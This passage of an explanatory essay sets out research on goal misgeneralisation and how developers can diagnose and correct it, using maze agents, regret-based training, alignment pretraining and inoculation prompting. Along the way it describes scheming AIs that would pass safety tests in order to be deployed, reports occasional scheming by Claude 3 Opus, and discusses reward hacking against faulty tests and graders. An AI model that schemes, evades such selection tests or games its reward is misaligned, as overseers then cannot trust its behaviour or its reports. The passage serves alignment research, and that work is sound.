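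The mouse's corner-seeking stage supports the premise that a simpler but worse goal can dominate for a while, although a difference in learning speed could also explain that stage. No one has tested whether a rule of thumb could replace a large language model's intended values in this way.

### Selection by consequences

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioural selection model accounts for both score and accessibility. It treats an AI's behaviour as the result of many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded actions. To predict which patterns will guide the AI after training, we ask what actions each would cause during training, and how much those actions would help the pattern persist.

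On this account, several kinds of motivation can do equally well in training if the AI is capable enough:

- A reward-seeker wants reward for its own sake.
- A schemer wants something that it can get only if it keeps its influence after training.
- A kludge is a collection of narrower motives, such as passing tests or pleasing users, that together earn full reward.

The intended motivation may earn less reward than all of these if the reward is flawed. For example, a coding model might sometimes earn more reward by satisfying a faulty test than by following its instructions.

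Since the reward cannot separate the leading candidates, Mallen and Shlegeris add an "implicit prior" that covers the effects of pretraining, the simplicity and number of possible goals, the speed of the reasoning and the path of training. They expect the result to resemble a sample from a Bayesian posterior, where a high score makes a motivation more likely without guaranteeing it. If pretraining made one kind of character especially likely, as in the persona selection model, the AI might keep that character even if another would earn slightly more reward.

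The language-model experiments support one part of this account, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model produces. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that many current models never learn certain ways of cheating that would earn more reward, because they never try them during training. A model might also be penalised early for a crude cheat, stop trying anything similar and never discover a subtler version that would earn more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their account will predict poorly if much of training works like this, since what training strengthens at each step would depend on everything it had strengthened before.

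Developers also select among finished models. They might offer a model high reward for doing something harmful and reject the model if it does. This would catch a reward-seeker more easily than a schemer, which has a reason to refuse because it aims to be deployed. The test could therefore remove reward-seekers and leave schemers, which are more dangerous.

There is some direct evidence that scheming can occur. Mallen and Shlegeris describe Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as scheming on rare occasions, to protect animal welfare in some contexts and to remain harmless in others, so scheming may not require one overriding goal. But the example does not show how training produced the behaviour, or whether a schemer was easier for training to reach than a reward-seeker or a kludge.

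In a later clarification, Mallen emphasised that the account leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on what advanced AIs want. An AI that thinks about its goals could revise them without training rewarding the change. Copies of an AI could also pass ideas to one another through a shared memory, as people do through culture. The goals most accessible to training would then be only a starting point. The mouse and the maze agents could not reflect on their goals, so experiments with them cannot show how far an AI might move from the goals it first learned.

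## Choosing what to change in training

An agent that pursues the wrong goal may need different data, a different starting point or a different objective, depending on how that goal scored in training. To find out which, developers need a second network that pursues the intended goal. They can often get one by training on situations where only that goal works, such as mazes with the cheese placed anywhere. They then compare the two networks' scores, including penalties, on the original training data.

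| Result | Likely diagnosis | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The scores are equal or nearly equal | The goals are tied | The data, so that the goals earn different rewards |
| The intended goal scores better | Training did not reach it | The starting point, the order of training or the steps along the way |
| The unwanted goal scores better | The objective favours it | The objective, or what the examples imply about the model's character |

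A network can also miss a better-scoring goal because a simpler goal has lower free energy. In that case, starting the network with the intended goal will not help for long, because it will drift to the simpler one.

### Breaking a tie

More varied data can break a tie between goals, but it is hard to know in advance how much variety is enough. In the coin game, moving the coin in 2% of levels prevented most failures. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tried shares of atypical levels from 0.001% to 10% in three maze games. When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training produced a corner-seeking mouse until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1% was enough.

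Their remedy is to train the agent mostly on the levels where it does worst compared with what is possible. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy π with the lowest worst-case regret, which means minimising

max over levels θ of [best return in θ − return of π in θ]

A corner-seeking mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when the cheese is far from it. An adversary that picks high-regret levels will therefore keep placing the cheese away from the corner, even if it wasn't designed to look for that particular wrong goal.

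Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that minimising worst-case regret rules out goal misgeneralisation, while maximising average return may not. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the goals conflict in 1% of training levels, and training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average. A mouse that always seeks the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training can accept it even if it fails nearly everywhere after deployment. Because the agent can see which level it is in, one policy can be optimal in every level, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum therefore falls short by at most 0.01 on any mix of the same levels. The proof doesn't cover which of the policies within 0.01 of the best average ordinary training will produce, which depends on accessibility and simplicity.

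In practice, the adversary keeps a buffer of levels, and the simpler of the two algorithms tested alternates between two steps:

1. Draw new levels from the usual generator, run the agent on them without updating it, and keep those with the highest estimated regret.
2. Draw levels from the buffer, train the agent on them and update their regret estimates.

The other algorithm, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the levels in the buffer. Every regret-based method produced a mouse that sought the cheese when only 1% of generated levels had the cheese outside the corner. ACCEL worked in all three games at every share above zero when the researchers gave it the exact regret.

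The free-energy formula may explain why a larger share helps. If the complexity of the two policies stayed the same, raising the share from 1% to 50% in the open-grid version of the game would cut the critical number of episodes from about 430,000 to about 5,700.

The method needs extra episodes just to estimate regret, and a simulator that can produce the informative levels. If those levels never arise, the simpler algorithm has nothing to replay, though ACCEL can still succeed if its edits can create them. The reward must also be correct in these rare levels, because otherwise the adversary would concentrate training on the levels where the developers specified it wrongly.

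Poor regret estimates can make the method worse than ordinary training. One practical estimate is the agent's highest return so far in a level minus its latest return there. In a game with keys and chests, the agent rarely earned a high return by chance in the levels that mattered, so the estimate was much too low and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. If developers suspect a particular proxy, they can measure what share of the levels the adversary picks penalise it. If that share is no higher than it is among all the levels the generator produces, this suggests that the method is failing.

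Language models have no simple equivalent of moving the cheese, and adding good examples can still leave two solutions that fit the training data equally well but differ in fewer situations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. The conversations ruled out behaving badly everywhere, but not behaving badly whenever a request looks like a coding task. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time. With the same mix, the rate was 25% when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. Reducing insecure code to 20% of the examples lowered that rate only to 22%.

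To find such failures, developers need to test the model on prompts that resemble the suspect training examples as well as on ordinary questions.

### When training does not reach the intended goal

If the intended goal scores better but training never finds it, developers can change training to make that goal easier to find. With a few worked solutions, language models learned to solve problems they had almost never solved alone, and a few levels with the cheese near the corner helped the mouse learn to seek cheese. Timing can matter too, since some models could no longer learn an ability from the same data if they saw the data too late.

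For a language model's general disposition, developers can add documents about well-behaved AI systems before they train it as an assistant. This resembles adding a seed crystal to a solution. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of the training text in some runs consisted of synthetic documents in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved well or badly. The researchers then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios:

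| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The difference remained after later training on conversations and preferences. When the models were also prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

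The documents also worked when added late. Adding them in only the last 1% of base-model training produced a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were spread throughout. The remedy can therefore take much less compute, but the result weakens the comparison with a seed, since the benefit didn't depend on shaping the model from the beginning. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target.

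Average performance on seven capability tests fell by 2–4 percentage points with the added documents. The documents also did not protect models against emergent misalignment. The researchers trained only one model per condition.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how firmly such documents fix a goal. They invented a world in which an AI assigns trading ships to jobs, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. A model with 110 billion parameters read 190 million tokens (pieces of text) about one of these motives. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, and tested it on cases where they conflicted:

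| Motive in the documents | Choices that followed it after tied examples | Choices that followed it when 2% of examples favoured the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

When the training examples fit both goals equally well, the documents determined which goal the model followed, as we would expect if training selects the goal nearest to the starting model. But 164 examples favoring the other goal were enough to reverse the model's preference in both cases, so the early goal did not last once the other one scored better.

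The result is also relevant to ties, because the contrary examples made up the same share of the data as the moved coins that changed behaviour in the coin game. A small amount of data can correct a goal if it is clear, or spoil one if it is mistaken.

The type of later training also mattered. In another model, the charter documents increased charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8% after reinforcement learning on tied tasks without written reasoning. With reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also found that the effects tended to disappear when models were trained to reason, whereas *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that benefits from documents about a model's constitution could persist through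 reinforcement learning. These studies used different documents and training methods, so developers need to test whether the effect survives their own later training.

Asking the model about its values would be a poor test. The two charter-trained models in the table endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, although one followed it 90% of the time and the other 13%. Making the charter's choice more expensive gave a better warning sign. The model fine-tuned on tied examples kept choosing it, while the model that had seen contrary examples became much less willing to choose it as the price rose.

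### When the unwanted goal scores best

If the unwanted goal scores better, better exploration or a better starting point may only delay the problem. The most direct remedy is to correct the reward. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements across dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training data. But someone must be able to recognise good behaviour well enough to reward it. If the model learns to satisfy the grader without doing the task, its reward will keep rising while its performance on independently checked tasks stalls.

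Developers can also penalise unwanted changes. Soligo and colleagues trained a model on bad medical advice with a KL penalty, which kept the harmful behaviour from spreading to other subjects. The penalty requires a set of questions on which the model's answers should stay the same, and it can block useful changes along with harmful ones. Developers also have to keep it in place, because the model became broadly misaligned when the researchers removed it and continued training.

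Inoculation prompting changes the instructions that accompany the training examples, but not the answers or the loss function. If a dataset contains insecure code, for example, developers add a prompt that asks for insecure code or tells the model to be malicious. The model can then fit the examples by following the prompt, without becoming malicious in general. The developers remove the prompt after training.

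In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried this on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 to use both Spanish and capitals. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They then fine-tuned models on insecure code, cheating at tasks and odd artistic tastes, each of which caused emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples nearly eliminated the broad misalignment, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

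Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the examples less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. The earlier calculation based on the persona account of Marks and colleagues shows how large the effect could be. When the user had not asked for insecure code, three examples of it made a generally malicious Assistant almost certain. If the user asks for the code and a careful Assistant is as likely as a malicious one to provide it, the same three examples leave the probability of a malicious Assistant at its original 1%.

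The inoculation prompt makes "misbehave when asked" fit the training data as well as "always misbehave", when it would otherwise fit worse. "Misbehave when asked" is also much closer to what an instruction-following model already does. Inoculation therefore relies on training to select the more accessible solution, which in this case is also the better one.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four other problems, including code that passes only the visible test, flattery and toxic replies. With two of the four prompts, one model trained entirely on cheating solutions wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. The prompts that most strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training generally worked best, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases. Developers can therefore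 choose a prompt without training a model on each one. However, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that standard prompts often failed to produce the behaviour at all, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests.

The method requires developers to know about the unwanted behaviour in advance. Small changes in wording also matter, as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Two of the six models tested became more likely to misbehave on request. Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection weakens with more training steps, possibly because training overrides the model's original interpretation of the prompt.

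The main weakness of inoculation prompting is that the prompt can still trigger the behaviour after training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, which can make a model adopt his persona. With the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the trained models gave his name as their own no more than 1% of the time when tested without a system prompt, compared with 31% without inoculation. When the researchers restored the prompt, the rate was nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also triggered the persona in some models.

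*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that bring back the behaviour most strongly produce internal activity most like the training prompt's. Similarity in meaning to the training prompt is therefore an unreliable guide to which prompts are safe. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied the method earlier in training, using an invented word, but cues resembling the training prompt still increased misalignment.

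Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers, rather than another model's, reduced the misalignment that returned with the inoculation prompt. In an experiment with false trivia answers, the model trained on its own answers gave misaligned answers to general questions 12% of the time when the prompt was restored, compared with 22% after training on another model's. The same change did not clearly help Qwen3-32B. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) studies a more direct repair, which trains the inoculated model to answer with the prompt as it would without it. Developers should also test such a repair with paraphrases of the prompt and opposite instructions, since a model could learn to ignore only the exact prompt.

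### How long to train and when to check

Training for longer helps if the intended goal has the better total score and the network can still move towards it. Many of the mice learned to seek cheese only after step 5,000. In the game with the dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that much longer training made ordinary agents only slightly less likely to misgeneralise.

More training does harm if the unwanted goal scores better and the network has not reached it yet. Transformers stopped being able to learn from context while their loss was still falling, and constraints against emergent misalignment failed after further passes through the data. If both goals score exactly the same, the score does not favour the intended one however long training runs, though weight decay or noise may slowly move the network towards one of the two.

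Developers can estimate which case they are in by saving several versions of the network during training and testing each one in situations where the goals conflict. Continuing is reasonable if behaviour improves along with the total score, but if behaviour gets worse while the score improves, they should stop and change the data or objective.

A check halfway through training can be trusted if complete runs of the same recipe have usually kept the property from that point on, and if the remaining training uses similar data and the same objective. Neither condition is enough alone. At step 5,000, a check of the mouse's goal would have been wrong about more than half of the final agents, even though the training setup never changed. The charter-trained model would have passed a check before fine-tuning, but 164 contrary examples would then have invalidated the result. A developer who plans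 to switch from supervised learning to reinforcement learning needs to repeat the check after the switch.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a mouse has trained in mazes where the cheese is in the top-left corner 99% of the time. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it takes an efficient route to the corner, avoiding walls and dead ends, and stops there. It can still navigate, so the failure is a misgeneralised goal.

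The developers train a second mouse with the cheese placed at random, and it learns to seek cheese. They want to compare the two mice on the original training mix, where the cheese is away from the corner in only 1% of mazes. If the cheese-seeker earns an average of 0.8 in those mazes and the corner-seeker earns 0.2, their average returns on the whole mix differ by only 0.006. This difference is too small to detect reliably in a sample of 256 mazes, because returns vary by about 0.2 from maze to maze and the standard error is therefore 0.0125, about twice the difference. The developers instead measure the 0.6 difference in the rare mazes separately and multiply it by 1%. They find no difference in the common mazes and almost none in weight penalties, so cheese-seeking scores slightly better on the original mix.

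That leaves two explanations. Training may have failed to reach cheese-seeking, or cheese-seeking may have too small an advantage to outweigh the simplicity of corner-seeking. To tell these apart, the developers continue training several copies of the cheese-seeking mouse on the original mix. If the copies kept seeking cheese, it would make sense to start future runs with randomly placed cheese and then switch to the usual mazes. Suppose instead that most of them gradually return to the corner.

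This rules out a better starting point as a lasting remedy, and longer training on the same mix is unlikely to help. Inoculation is also a poor fit, because the reward already favours the right goal and the mouse has no instruction to follow. The developers need to give the rare mazes more weight in training. They could make more of them by hand, since they now know the proxy, but regret-based training may also reveal other proxies they haven't noticed. Regret-based training worked in Abdel Sadek's version of this game when the rare mazes made up 1% of the mix.

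They retrain with the regret-based method and track what share of the adversary's mazes have the cheese away from the corner. If the share stays near 1%, they check the regret estimates, using a path-finding program to calculate the best possible return in each maze. If the share rises, they test the new mouse on cheese positions and wall layouts kept out of training, and repeat the test at several later points in the run.
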